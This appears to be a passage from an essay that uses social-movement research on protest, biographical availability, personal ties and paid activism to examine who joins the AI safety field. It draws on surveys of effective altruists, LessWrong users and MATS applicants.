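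The willingness question is worded on the assumption that the respondent strongly opposes what the government is doing, so it measures how ready people are to act on an opinion they already hold. This is close to the gap that matters in AI safety, between people who think AI is dangerous and people who would do something about it.

Under 1% of people who said they definitely would not protest had done so, as had 3% of those who said they probably would not. Most people who were willing to protest had not done so either. Only 13% of those who said they probably would protest had done so, and only 23% of those who said they definitely would.

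Beyerlein and Hipp then estimated two equations together. In simplified form, they are:

willingness = A × constraint + other factors

protest = B × willingness + C × constraint + other factors

A is the effect of a constraint, such as a full-time job, on a person's willingness to protest. B is the effect of willingness on actually protesting. C is the constraint's effect on protesting among people who are equally willing. If constraints stop willing people from protesting, C should be negative. If they reduce protest only by making people less willing, C should be about zero, and the whole effect on protest should be A × B.

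For example, Beyerlein and Hipp compared full-time workers with students. A was -0.486 and B was 0.584, so the effect through willingness was -0.486 × 0.584 = -0.284. These numbers are on the scale of a statistical model and aren't percentages. A drop of 0.284 would lower a 13% chance of having protested to roughly 8%.

Marriage had a similar effect. Beyerlein and Hipp estimated that married people were about 40% less willing to protest than otherwise similar single people. Their model predicted that 16% of married people and 27.5% of single people would be very willing to protest, while 30% of married people and 18.5% of single people would be very unwilling. Divorced and widowed people were also less willing than single people.

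C was not statistically distinguishable from zero for marriage, children, employment or age. On this evidence, constraints reduce the number of people willing to protest but do not affect which of those people go on to protest. That would explain the puzzling results of the earlier studies, which had looked for an effect among people who were already willing.

### How firm the result is

The evidence that constraints make people less willing to protest is stronger than the evidence that they have no effect on whether willing people actually protest. Only about 120 respondents had protested, which is a small number for working out what separates protesters from equally willing people who stayed at home. The estimate of C for marriage was -0.095, but the margin of error runs from about -0.5 to +0.3, so marriage could hold back willing people about as much as it reduces willingness.

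The result for work is weaker than the one for marriage because it depends on the comparison with students, who were only 2.8% of the sample, or about 37 people. The estimate of C for full-time workers was also large and positive (0.915), but too imprecise to be significant. If it were right, full-time workers would be more likely than students to have protested, despite being less willing.

All the answers come from a single survey, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. People reported how willing they were in 1996 and what they had done in the five years before, and having been on a march may make a person more willing to go on another. Beyerlein and Hipp reran their model assuming that protest affects willingness as strongly as willingness affects protest, and then assuming that the effect of protest on willingness is twice as strong. The effects of marriage and work on willingness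 remained both times. But these checks do not deal with the possibility that activism affects marriage, and some people may be single because of the life they led as activists. Half of the Freedom Summer volunteers were married when McAdam traced them in the 1980s, against 72% of those who had withdrawn, according to Contretemps.

The effect of marriage also differed between men and women. Beyerlein and Hipp found that unmarried women were more willing to protest than married women, whether or not they had jobs or children, and that wives in two-earner families with children were particularly unwilling. Among men, no combination of marriage, children and work made a significant difference. Beyerlein and Hipp attributed this to the "second shift", the housework and childcare that fall mainly to wives even when both partners have jobs. If the same were true of AI safety, marriage would keep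 many women who worry about AI out of the field and make little difference to men who share that worry.

Having children did not reduce willingness to protest. Parents with more children aged 6 to 12 were slightly more willing, perhaps because schools and safe streets matter more to them. This fits the suspicion that children can motivate their parents enough to make up for the time that childcare takes.

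The result that fits the theory worst is that willingness rose until about age 44 and then fell, the opposite of the predicted curve. But the model controls for marriage, children and work, so the age curve compares people who are alike in those respects. If young people are more available because they are single and not yet working, that advantage should show up under marriage and employment instead. So the curve is evidence against the idea that youth itself makes people willing, but not against the idea that being unattached does.

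To explain the peak, Beyerlein and Hipp suggested that young people may depend on their parents and have little experience of protest, and that older people may be in worse health or have more respect for authority. The peak may also have to do with the year of the survey. Someone who was 44 in 1996 turned 18 in about 1970, at the height of the protests against the Vietnam War. If that generation was more willing to protest than others, the peak should have moved to older ages in later surveys, but a single survey can't show whether it did.

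### Later work over time

The next step would be to follow the same people through a first job, a marriage and a first child to see whether their willingness falls before their activism does, but no study seems to have done this. The closest is *Predicting the Onset, Evolution, and Postgraduate Impact of College Activism* (2022), which McAdam worked on. The researchers surveyed one class of students over six years, from before college until two years after graduation, and interviewed some of them twice.

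They found that students' predisposition to activism when they arrived strongly predicted how active they became. Earlier research had suggested that predisposition matters little. The two findings are consistent if the earlier researchers had mostly studied people who were already committed, since such people differ little in how much they care about the cause. Beyerlein and Hipp made the same argument about constraints.

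The study provides little evidence about constraints themselves, though, because members of one college class are nearly all the same age and few will have married or had children by graduation. It does suggest that two equally unattached students may behave very differently depending on what they cared about before anyone tried to recruit them.

### Constraints that organisers create

Reed (2022), in *Mental health, availability to participate in social change, and social movement accessibility*, draws on material from about 130 respondents to object that calling constraints "personal" implies the problem lies with the person. People with illnesses and disabilities often face obstacles to taking part in movements, and disability scholars have long argued that an environment can itself be disabling. Reed therefore wants to balance biographical availability with "movement accessibility", or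 how far a movement's own arrangements let people take part.

The point also applies to people without disabilities. Freedom Summer was hard for a working parent to join because volunteers had to spend several weeks in another state and bring bond money. Its organisers had reasons for these requirements, but they could have found other work for people who had to stay at home. In AI safety, a parent may be unavailable for a full-time fellowship in another city but available to do the same research part time from home. Whether that parent counts as constrained depends on which kinds of work are offered.

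This makes the concept harder to test, because a survey that records only marriage, children, work and age leaves out what the movement asks of people, which also determines their availability. It also offers another explanation of why recruits to a movement are unattached. Organisers who design every opening around people who can move city at a month's notice will recruit people who can do that. On this view, the field can recruit people in different circumstances by changing what it asks of them.

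Reed's objection doesn't explain everything, however. Respondents to the General Social Survey were considering an ordinary march, which is about as open an event as a movement can organise, and married women were still much less willing to go than single women. Beyerlein and Hipp found a very similar pattern for willingness to attend a public protest meeting, which demands even less. Better arrangements may bring in some constrained people, but probably not all of them.

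### Cost as a filter on the willing

Personal constraints do seem to reduce the number of people who agree with a cause and are willing to act on it. But among people who have already shown they are willing, by applying or joining, there is little sign that the least constrained are the ones who act. Those who act seem to differ from the rest in their earlier activism and whom they know. So the initial claim about AI safety, that personal constraints decide which sympathisers act, is too simple.

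If biographical availability matters in AI safety, it should therefore affect who thinks of applying and who applies, and have much less effect on which applicants turn up. Surveys of fellows or staff can show that recruits are young and single, but to show that this is why they joined, we would have to compare them with sympathisers who have taken no action.

It also means that polls about the danger of AI, such as David Shor's, overstate how many people the field could mobilize. Many of the worried voters would presumably be unwilling to act, perhaps partly because of their families and jobs.

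Marching competes with a job for the same hours, but most AI safety work does not, because a paid fellowship or a post at a laboratory replaces the job. A person who takes one has to give up their old salary and career instead. For these recruits, having a job matters less as a constraint than how good the job is and who else depends on the income from it.

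## How young, unattached and technically skilled the recruits are

The second step of the argument from low cost is that recruits are young, unattached and not yet settled in a career. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety staff as a whole to check this familiar picture. The evidence comes from groups that overlap with them: alignment researchers who answered an online questionnaire, applicants to the research fellowship MATS, and members of the effective altruist and rationalist communities, many of whom work on something else.

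### Age at joining and age now

Effective altruists have surveyed their own community every year or two since 2014. The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents, with a median age of 31. They first became involved at a median age of 24, when many people are finishing a degree or starting a first job. The age at joining matters more here because biographical availability is about how free people were when they joined. Someone who became involved at 24 with no partner may be married by the time they answer a survey.

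The community's median age rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024. It would have risen by ten years if nobody had joined or left, so younger people must have joined or older ones left. But newcomers are also getting older, averaging about 28 in recent years compared with about 25 among the earliest members. The share of undergraduates among respondents fell from 17.7% in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. If the same happened in AI safety, the field grew while its recruits became less available on this measure.

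The rise in joining age may be smaller than it appears. The 2024 data leaves out early members who have since left, and if those who joined young were more likely to stay, the early groups would look younger than they were. Becoming involved in effective altruism can mean just going to a discussion group or giving to charity. People who move on to AI safety work usually do so later, so they are probably older than 24 when they start.

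The most direct evidence about alignment researchers comes from a survey of about 125 people in the field, run in early 2024 by AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported that most respondents were under 30. AE Studio recruited them by posting on LessWrong and donated $40 to a good cause for each one.

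A reader who had given up halfway through the questionnaire suspected that busy senior people had done the same, which would make the sample too junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Also, 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Most respondents were therefore probably in the field, but older researchers may still have been less inclined to answer.

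AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. Most were over 30, and as a group they were older than the people who had taken up the work. This age gap is only weak evidence for the claim about cost, because the effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. Many of them had no strong wish to work on AI safety, so we can't learn much from their age about what kept sympathisers away.

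Rationalists are about as old as effective altruists. The median respondent to the 2024 LessWrong census was 31, compared with 29 a year earlier. But the number of respondents halved from 558 to 279, so the two groups may not be comparable. Nobody seems to have published the ages of people who joined AI safety in 2025 or 2026.

### Partners and children

There don't seem to be any published figures on marriage or children among people who work on AI safety. The LessWrong census covers both, but only 15% of its 2024 respondents gave AI as their profession. Of those who answered the question about relationships, 27% were married, 28% were in a relationship and 45% were single, so a minority were unattached.

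In 2024, 83% of respondents had no children, close to the 85% in 2023 and the 82.5% in *2022 Survey Results*. Youth doesn't fully explain this. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents were 37 or older, and even if all the parents were in that group, about a third of it would be childless. The actual share must be higher, since some of the parents were surely younger than 37.

It is harder to say whether 27% is a low marriage rate for people of this age. *EA Relationship Status* (2020), prompted by a friend's remark that fewer effective altruists were married than one might expect, used the 2018 EA Survey to work out marriage rates by age. But the public data had no separate entry for people aged 35 to 44, and the over-65 group seemed to include them by mistake. Those are the ages at which a reluctance to marry would be easiest to distinguish from marrying late.

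All these figures also describe people at the time of the survey. Some respondents have married since they joined, so the share who were married when they joined must have been lower than it is now. This strengthens the claim about availability, but nobody knows by how much.

The available figures are also least informative about marriage, the factor for which the theory has the strongest support. The best-documented fact about these communities is that few of their members have children, but in Beyerlein and Hipp's data marriage, rather than parenthood, made people less willing to protest. That effect was clear only among women, and most AI safety recruits are men.

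### Skills and occupations

Recruits' technical training is easier to document than their family lives. More than half of LessWrong survey respondents in 2024 worked or studied in computing, including 37% in practical jobs such as programming. Effective altruists have a wider mix of occupations. In the EA Survey, 57% had full-time jobs and 23% were students, with some overlap, so most respondents were not students with free summers.

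Nearly 30% of the respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, partly because the movement has put more effort into recruiting there. As with Freedom Summer, campus recruiting could by itself explain why so many members are young and unmarried.

Applicants to MATS became more highly educated, at least until recently. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers five successive cohorts, the last of which began in summer 2026. Between the first and the fourth, the share of applicants at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, while the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%. In its written summary, MATS instead describes a trend towards applicants with fewer formal credentials, but the summary's claim that the bachelor's share grew doesn't match the table. The doctoral share did drop to 8% in the fifth cohort, but the percentages for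 that cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop may just reflect missing answers.

A larger share of applicants with doctoral training would probably mean older applicants with more years invested in a career. The number of applicants nearly doubled over the same five cohorts, from 1,184 to 2,210. Through the fourth cohort, the newcomers were no less established than earlier applicants, though we would expect them to be if easy entry mainly attracted people with no other commitments.

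Recruits are technically skilled partly because programmes select for technical skill. In the empirical track of its summer 2026 cohort, MATS based 50% of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical ability (machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics) and 15% on soft skills. MATS (2026) also found that in three cohorts a standard coding test had predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Selection like this produces technically skilled fellows regardless of what they give up to take part, so their skills are poor evidence that they had little to lose.

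The same skills also raise the opportunity cost of joining, as they did for Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down Amazon. This is some evidence against the view that recruits sacrifice little.

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into AI safety, asked people interested in the subject what would help them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares the answers of 89 people from industry and 31 from academia. The academics were less worried about funding, which surprised the author. A possible explanation is that a doctoral student may already have a stipend and could change topic without losing it, whereas an engineer would have to give up a salary. The woman who ran the survey estimated that about half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, so the sample isn't representative of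 any wider group. But the respondents had shown an interest and mostly hadn't joined, which makes them closer to the sympathisers in the theory than any sample of fellows.

Some recruits already had long careers. According to the MATS staff page, one research manager spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team before changing careers in 2025 through an AI safety course and AI Safety Camp. Another had worked at Google for 12 years. Both help run the programme rather than take part as fellows, and two cases can't show how common such moves are.

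### Compared with other AI researchers

Recruits look young next to the general population, but so do almost all AI researchers. If AI safety draws its technical staff from this group, they will be young even if age and family had no effect on who joined. Comparing recruits with AI researchers who work on other things is more informative.

Interviews with 97 machine learning researchers give a rough idea of ages in the field. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed them about AI risk in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Their estimated median age was 30, with a range of 19 to 56, assuming that everyone finished a first degree at 22.

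| Group | Date | People | Median age | Men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues | 2024 | About 125 | Under 30 | 84% |
| AI researchers interviewed about risk | 2022 | 97 | About 30 | 90% |
| Respondents to the EA Survey | 2024 | 2,078 | 31 | 69% |
| Respondents to the LessWrong census | 2024 | 279 | 31 | 81% |
| MATS applicants who gave their gender | 2026 | 1,373 | Not published | 67% |

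Alignment researchers may be a little younger than the researchers Gates interviewed, but the figures are too coarse to tell. The estimated ages are probably slightly low, because many people finish a first degree after 22, particularly outside the United States, where most of the interviewees had studied. But people who submit conference papers are a young group within AI research, and 38 of the 97 interviewees were doctoral students.

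If having little to give up made people much more likely to join AI safety, AI researchers under 30 might move into the field at twice the rate of those over 30. If half of all AI researchers are under 30, two-thirds of the recruits would then be under 30. Berg and colleagues describe the proportion only as a majority, which could mean 52% or 70%. Samples of about 100 people are just large enough to distinguish two-thirds from a half. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could calculate the exact share, which would be more useful than the median age of effective altruists.

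Even if recruits were clearly younger, availability would not be the only possible explanation, because younger researchers are also more likely to agree with the cause. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also covers a survey of machine learning researchers from the summer of 2022, in which those with five years of experience or less thought the risks from advanced AI were greater than more experienced researchers did. If most sympathisers are young, the workforce may be young for that reason alone. Separating the two explanations would require comparing young and old researchers who are equally worried.

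The interviews also give some idea of why AI researchers stay away. Gates asked 55 of them whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The uninterested researchers mostly cited other research priorities or a lack of the right skills or position. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

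Family commitments don't appear among the main reasons. However, people might not mention a new baby in a professional conversation, and Gates tended to skip the question with researchers who had already rejected the arguments. The answers suggest that most of these researchers never reached the point where a spouse or a mortgage would have been the deciding factor.

### Why most of them are men

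Among the alignment researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed, men outnumbered women by about 9 to 1. The survey also reports that 84% of respondents were men, which fits that ratio if about 7% were neither men nor women. Of the 97 AI researchers Gates interviewed, 87 were men and eight were women. Technical AI safety was therefore about as male as the occupation it recruits from, so the gender gap can be explained without supposing that the cost of joining kept women out in particular.

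The proportion of women is higher in groups further from that occupation. In 2024, 26% of effective altruists were women. MATS applicants' preferred subjects also differed by gender, with the largest surplus of men in interpretability and the largest surplus of women in AI governance. The male majority in technical research may not extend to policy, but there are no comparable figures for policy staff.

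*Gender as a Mediator of the Activist Experience* (McAdam, 1992), which draws on the Freedom Summer applications, argues that gender affected who reached Mississippi, what they did there and how it changed their lives afterwards. Women who applied were less likely than men to go, and parents objected more strongly to a daughter taking the risk than to a son. In Mississippi, women mostly taught in the project's schools or worked in its community centres, while men did more of the voter registration, which was more dangerous.

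His findings suggest looking separately at three points where women might drop out: before they apply, when organisers choose among applicants, and after they have an offer. MATS has data on the first two. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women made up 24% of applicants who gave their gender in the seventh cohort and 31% in the tenth, in summer 2026. Mentors accepted men and women at about the same rate. Across the four cohorts, 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women met the mentors' standard, a gap that could easily be due to chance. MATS had to estimate who met the standard in two of the cohorts, but the pattern is much the same in the other two.

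The shortage of women at MATS arises mostly before anyone applies. The number of male applicants for each woman fell from 4.6 in winter 2023–24 to 2.1 in summer 2026. That drop is too fast to come from changes in how much housework women do or how often they marry. MATS couldn't tell whether its own efforts or a wider change in who was interested brought in more women. The figures stop at selection, so they don't show whether women turn down offers more often than men, a question McAdam's findings raise.

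The roles that men and women chose in the EA Survey somewhat resemble the division of labour in Mississippi. Research was the main way of having an impact through their careers for 20% of men and 14% of women. Women more often named building organisations (13% against 8%), building the community or communications. In 1964 the project's staff assigned much of the work, whereas the survey's respondents were describing their own strategies, which may follow from their training. In either case, the kind of work on offer affects who joins, and a field that mostly advertised posts for machine learning engineers would attract mostly men whatever stipend it paid.

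### Which parts of the portrait hold

"Young" accurately describes people's age when they first encounter the community, and probably alignment researchers in 2024, though youth doesn't clearly set them apart from other AI researchers. "Unattached" is right about children in the LessWrong community but wrong about partners, and there is no evidence either way for AI safety staff. "Technically skilled" is well supported for the research half of the field, but those skills command high pay elsewhere, which counts against the idea that joining was cheap.

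It is therefore plausible but unproven that recruits had few personal constraints, and there is almost no evidence that they had fewer than comparable people who stayed away. A survey could test the second claim by asking AI safety staff and equally worried machine learning researchers who never joined about their partners, children and income at a particular date, such as the year the staff moved into the field.

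## Personal ties and the rationalist and effective altruist networks

Two machine learning researchers may be equally worried about AI and equally free to change jobs, but only one may have a friend at a safety organisation. The argument from low cost relies on such friendships in its third step, which is that the rationalist and effective altruist communities had already put likely recruits in touch with one another and with employers. McAdam's Freedom Summer results make this plausible. In his 1988 book, quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages*, he judged that the volunteers were hardly more committed than those who stayed at home, but that their ties left them better placed to act.

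### What a tie does for a recruit

Activists tend to know other activists. In *Socialization, Connection, and the Structure/Agency Gap* (2001), the sociologist Florence Passy argued that these ties help form a person's views, connect the person to an opening, and shape the decision to take it. She surveyed 646 members of the Bern Declaration, the Swiss solidarity organisation, and drew on the life histories of 11 members.

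François, one of the most active members, traced his anger about global inequality to Christian summer camps. He knew little about the Bern Declaration until Charles, a friend from the camps, told him about its group at a vigil. Many members had a similar history. Before joining, 59% had belonged to other organisations, mostly churches and left-wing groups, and 79% came in through an organisation or someone they knew.

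Recruiters also changed what people thought their own efforts could achieve. Josette joined after a friend explained that the group put pressure on the Swiss government and companies, which seemed to her more useful than giving money. Members who only paid their dues tended to think that the organisation did good work but that they had little to add. One said he lacked the skills.

Members also did more if a close friend or a very active member had recruited them, while recruitment by an acquaintance made no difference to how much they did. Passy contrasts this with the labour market, where the sociologist Mark Granovetter had argued in 1973 that weak ties are especially useful. AI safety work is usually both a job and a cause, so people may hear about a vacancy from an acquaintance but need a close friend to persuade them to give up a career for it.

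Passy surveyed only people who had joined and relied on their memories of how it happened. Their ties and earlier memberships together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how active they were.

### Ties that hold people back

McAdam (2001), in *Beyond Structural Analysis*, criticized most research of this kind for surveying only activists. Everyone has many ties, and some of them discourage activism. These surveys miss people who had a friend in the movement but stayed out, perhaps because someone else they cared about opposed it.

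In 1993 Doug McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen proposed that a person's decision to join depends on four conditions. Someone has to ask them. They have to see taking part as an expression of an identity they value, such as being a Christian. The people who normally support them in that identity have to approve, and nobody they rely on for another important identity can strongly object. So a tie matters most when it supports an identity the person already holds. *How Protesting Depends on Peers* (Biggs, 2016) summarises their evidence that Freedom Summer applicants were more likely to go if they belonged to an organisation and expressed a matching identity on the application form, for example if a church member explained the decision in Christian terms.

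A close friend can meet several of these conditions at once by asking the person to join, explaining why the cause suits them, and approving when they agree. McAdam and Paulsen thought this made recruitment much more likely to succeed.

Effective altruism suits recruitment through friends. Its members think of themselves as people who choose a career by how much good it does, so a friend who argues that AI safety does the most good is asking them to act in character. A doctoral student whose supervisor thinks that talk of human extinction is unscientific would feel pressure not to join. The student may also have friends in AI safety, and a survey that counted only those friends would overestimate how strongly the student's ties favoured joining.

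McAdam also pointed out that personal ties can't explain how a movement begins, because it has no members yet for anyone to know. Some of the earliest people in AI safety must have come to it by reading about it.

The same ties can also matter more in one place than another. In 1988 Roberto Fernandez and McAdam published a comparison of Freedom Summer applicants from the University of California at Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin at Madison. They mapped the organisations that applicants at each university had in common and measured each applicant's position in that network. After they allowed for personal background, position still predicted which Wisconsin applicants went to Mississippi, but not which Berkeley applicants did.

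One possible reason is that Berkeley had so much activism that even poorly connected applicants could find support there. The Free Speech Movement, a student revolt, broke out there a few months later. If this explanation is right, knowing the right people should matter less for someone who wants to enter AI safety in San Francisco or London than for someone in a city with no organisations and few sympathisers.

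### Views, openings and decisions in AI safety

LessWrong and the university reading groups have let people work through arguments about AI with others who take them seriously. Effective altruism has also changed what its members care about. According to the researchers who run the EA Survey, about 60% of the members who put the long-term future first, a group that includes many people worried about AI, had earlier prioritized a different cause. Someone might come to a meeting because of an interest in malaria nets and become an alignment researcher years later. They would then have developed through their network the concern that the theory treats as a starting point.

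People in these communities also tell each other about openings. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's future. According to a rough breakdown, 50 to 60% of its applicants heard of it through the effective altruist community, including its events and personal connections, and another 10 to 15% through training programmes such as MATS. Fewer than 5% found it by searching online.

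Employers say that contacts also help people get jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which asked AI safety organisations what they look for in a hire, advises candidates to go to events and get to know people, especially in Washington. It gives EA Global, the effective altruists' own conference, as one example.

Friends and partners probably matter most for the decision to join. If half of a person's friends have left technology companies for AI safety, turning down a large salary no longer looks eccentric. A spouse who shares the worry about AI may encourage a move that another spouse would oppose, which is one reason marriage is only a rough measure of constraint.

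### How ties make joining cheaper

People with contacts in AI safety need less time to find a way into the field. When AI Safety Support asked people in 2021 what would help them, a substantial share wanted something that already existed. The woman who ran the survey recalled this in a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, but could only estimate the share as between 20% and 70%. Even at the lower end, one in five respondents didn't know about something that a friend in the field could have told them about.

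Rationalists in Berkeley often share houses, so a new fellow who knows someone in one may also save on rent for the summer. If an ordinary room cost $2,000 a month and a friend's spare room cost half that, the fellow would save $3,000 over three months and would not have to find a flat from another continent. Freedom Summer's organisers similarly placed volunteers with local families.

References may save candidates the most time. Employers surveyed by 80,000 Hours wanted evidence that candidates could do the work, and strongly recommended publishing it through projects, blog posts and videos. People with no contacts can prove themselves this way, but they have to do so in their own time and usually without pay. A candidate recommended by a trusted colleague may need less of this evidence.

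Networks and biographical availability are therefore compatible explanations of who joins. A father of two with no contacts in the field might have to spend a year of evenings building a portfolio, while the same man with a former colleague at a safety organisation might get an interview within a month. His family commitments are the same in both cases, but he gives up much less to join in the second.

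Availability also affects personal ties, because making friends takes free time. A single 24-year-old can go to weekly meetings, spend weekends at conferences and move into a shared house. The best-connected people in these communities may often be the least constrained, so it is hard to tell from a list of recruits whether their freedom or their friends led them to join.

Passy found that personal ties were related to nearly every perception she measured, including how much people thought their own contribution would achieve, but not to whether members felt short of time. This suggests limits to how much ties can ease the burden of joining. A friend can shorten a job search, for example, without giving anyone more free time. The finding fits the evidence that constraints mainly affect who is willing to act, while ties help determine which willing people actually do.

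### First contact and what came after it

In the 2024 EA Survey, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, more than from any other source. Of those who gave details, 35% named a friend and 17% a family member or partner. Another 15.8% had first heard of it from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. The share introduced by personal contacts had fallen from 22.6% in *EA Survey 2022*.

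Personal ties remained at least as important for getting involved. Respondents could choose every factor that had mattered, and 45% chose personal contact with effective altruists, compared with 44% in 2022 and about 30% in the surveys up to 2020. More people seem to be hearing about the movement from strangers, but they still join largely through people they know.

The contrast is sharper between respondents who described themselves as highly engaged and those who did not.

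| Important for getting involved (2024) | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal contact with effective altruists | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| A local or university group | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| The EA Global conference | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| A book | 36.1% | 18.3% |
| Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists | 20.6% | 31% |
| GiveWell, which recommends charities | 30.9% | 38.2% |

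Meeting people is associated with deep involvement far more strongly than reading a blog or a charity recommendation is, much as in Passy's survey. Part of this association is circular, because the effective altruism survey's definition of considerable engagement mentioned going to EA Global, and people who go to more events meet more effective altruists. Someone who became committed by reading alone would also probably have made friends in the movement by the time they took the survey.

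Men and women also tended to hear of effective altruism in different ways. About a quarter of the women had first heard of it from someone they knew, compared with 15% of the men. The men were about three times as likely to have heard of it from Astral Codex Ten and twice as likely from LessWrong. If AI safety found its early recruits through those two sites, it was drawing on a mostly male audience before stipends or family commitments affected who could join.

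Some of these numbers depend on how respondents heard about the survey. Nearly 15% found it through Astral Codex Ten, and excluding them cuts that blog's share of first contacts from 8.4% to 4.6%. All the figures describe effective altruists rather than AI safety staff.

The closest comparable information on AI safety staff comes from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes surveys in 2020 and 2023 that asked a few hundred people, including staff at AI laboratories and safety organisations, what had influenced their careers. The philanthropy's staff concluded that earlier efforts to draw people into the field had large effects. But their job is to fund such efforts, and most respondents had entered this kind of work or seemed likely to. The surveys left out people on whom those efforts had no effect.

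### Did the network recruit them, or did they find it?

Another objection to all this evidence is that people make friends with those who resemble them. If people who worry about AI seek one another out on LessWrong, safety staff will know many other safety staff even if no friend ever changed anyone's mind. In the EA Survey's open answers, 24% of respondents had found the network by coming across material on their own, for instance by searching for an ethical career.

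Biggs separated the two using surveys of American college students. Researchers asked students entering college in 1967, before they had met their classmates, how likely they were to protest. They surveyed some of the same students again at the start of 1970, when almost half had protested. Biggs used the answers of 11,355 students at 171 colleges. For each student, he calculated the proportion of the other new students who had thought there was some chance that they would protest.

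Students who had arrived among more potential protesters were more likely to protest themselves, even after allowing for over thirty other factors, including their own expectations. The odds of protesting were almost twice as high at a college near the top of the range as at one near the bottom, so a student with a one in three chance of protesting at the lower college would have had a nearly even chance at the higher one. The effect also held for students who had expected not to protest, who presumably had not picked a college for its activism. It disappeared for students who changed colleges and so spent less time with these classmates.

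This is good evidence that peers influence one another, but Biggs found that most of the difference between colleges came from the kind of students who enrolled, and that influence then widened the gap. He also cites an experiment at Wisconsin that found less influence. The university assigned roommates at random, and having a roommate who talked about politics led students to join more organisations but had no detectable effect on their political participation, which included protest.

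AI safety's networks probably work in a similar way, attracting people already inclined to worry about AI and then making them more likely to act. Nobody knows how much each process contributes, because nobody has measured views about AI among a large group of students before any of them met the community. This matters less for the argument from low cost, because people who sought out LessWrong when they were already worried can still get a spare room and a reference from friends they make there.

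### Coming in from outside

University AI safety groups can recruit students whom effective altruist groups do not attract. An organiser of the MIT group reported in 2023 that it had received about five times as many applications as the university's effective altruist programmes, with similar publicity. Around two dozen applicants were top performers in international competitions or had significant research experience, and few of them had taken part in effective altruist activities. The organiser described similar patterns at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, and someone at Carnegie Mellon said that AI safety and effective altruist events there drew mostly different people.

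These groups had closer ties to the older networks than their membership suggests. The organiser had previously run the effective altruist group at Stanford, and noted that effective altruists did much of the organising and wrote much of the reading material. A student who had never heard of effective altruism could still have been invited because of it. The organiser also guessed that many of the people who would matter most to the field had come to it through effective altruism. Other people in the discussion knew of students who had been through an AI safety group, could not find a safety job or did not want one, and ended up working to make AI more capable.

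Paid videos reach people much further from these networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for people who already made online videos about other subjects, such as romance novels or climate change. Most of the dozen or so fellows, seven of whom were women, were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI paid for drew 1.8 million.

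Watching a video is still a long way from joining the field, though. A video can do for a viewer what summer camps did for François, but the viewer then has no one like Charles to ask about joining. Some viewers do want to go further, since many respondents to AI Safety Support's survey probably came from Rob Miles's YouTube audience.

News reaches people whether or not they have activist friends, as the jump in PauseAI's sign-ups after Jacob Coxon's resignation showed. Open applications to programmes such as MATS also give outsiders a formal way in. But we can't tell from the number of applicants how many already knew someone in the field, and applicants still have an advantage if a friend has applied before.

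Recent entrants probably depend less on the older networks for hearing about AI safety. Among effective altruists surveyed, 39.1% in 2014 gave LessWrong as their first point of contact, compared with fewer than 10% in 2024. There is much weaker evidence that the way people find jobs has changed. The Inquirer reports that wealthy donors behind effective altruism paid for the pipeline that took people into laboratories, think tanks and government. 80,000 Hours, which came out of effective altruism, now concentrates on AI and introduces outsiders to the field. Someone who learns about the danger from a video in 2026 may well find that the next step is a careers adviser, conference or fellowship that the older networks set up.

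## Paying activists: what movement theory predicts

A friend in the field can save a recruit some rent and months of job-hunting, but only money can replace the income the recruit gives up. The fourth step in the argument from low cost is that stipends and salaries replaced that income for people joining AI safety. Socialists were already debating around 1900 whether working-class movements should pay their leaders. Sociologists later disagreed about whether pay attracts people who care less about a cause or lets the people who care most work on it full time.

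### Why a salary solves the free-rider problem

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people with a shared interest so often fail to act on it. He argued that everyone benefits when a group succeeds, including those who did nothing, so each person would rather leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose a year of AI safety work would cost someone $60,000 in lost pay and lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten million. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth $10 million to that person, the year's work is worth $1 to them, so a self-interested person would keep their old job. But if all eight billion people alive gained the same $1, the work would be worth $8 billion in total.

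Olson's solution was the selective incentive, a reward that only contributors receive or a punishment for everyone else. A salary is the simplest example. If the same person is offered $65,000 for the year, they will take it even if they care nothing about the extra $1.

But someone has to pay the salary, and a donor who gives $65,000 also gets only $1 of safety in return. The sociologist Pamela Oliver (1983), in *The Mobilization of Paid and Volunteer Activists in the Neighborhood Movement*, pointed out that the theory is incomplete unless it explains who pays. One possible funder she mentions is a person who cares a lot about the cause and has more money than time. The wealthy donors who fund much of AI safety fit that description.

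Olson's argument is also weaker for people who count benefits to others. Effective altruists try to count benefits to everyone, and someone who fully did so would see $8 billion of good for $60,000 and need no persuading. Few people are that impartial, but recruits who try to be may need a salary mainly to live on.

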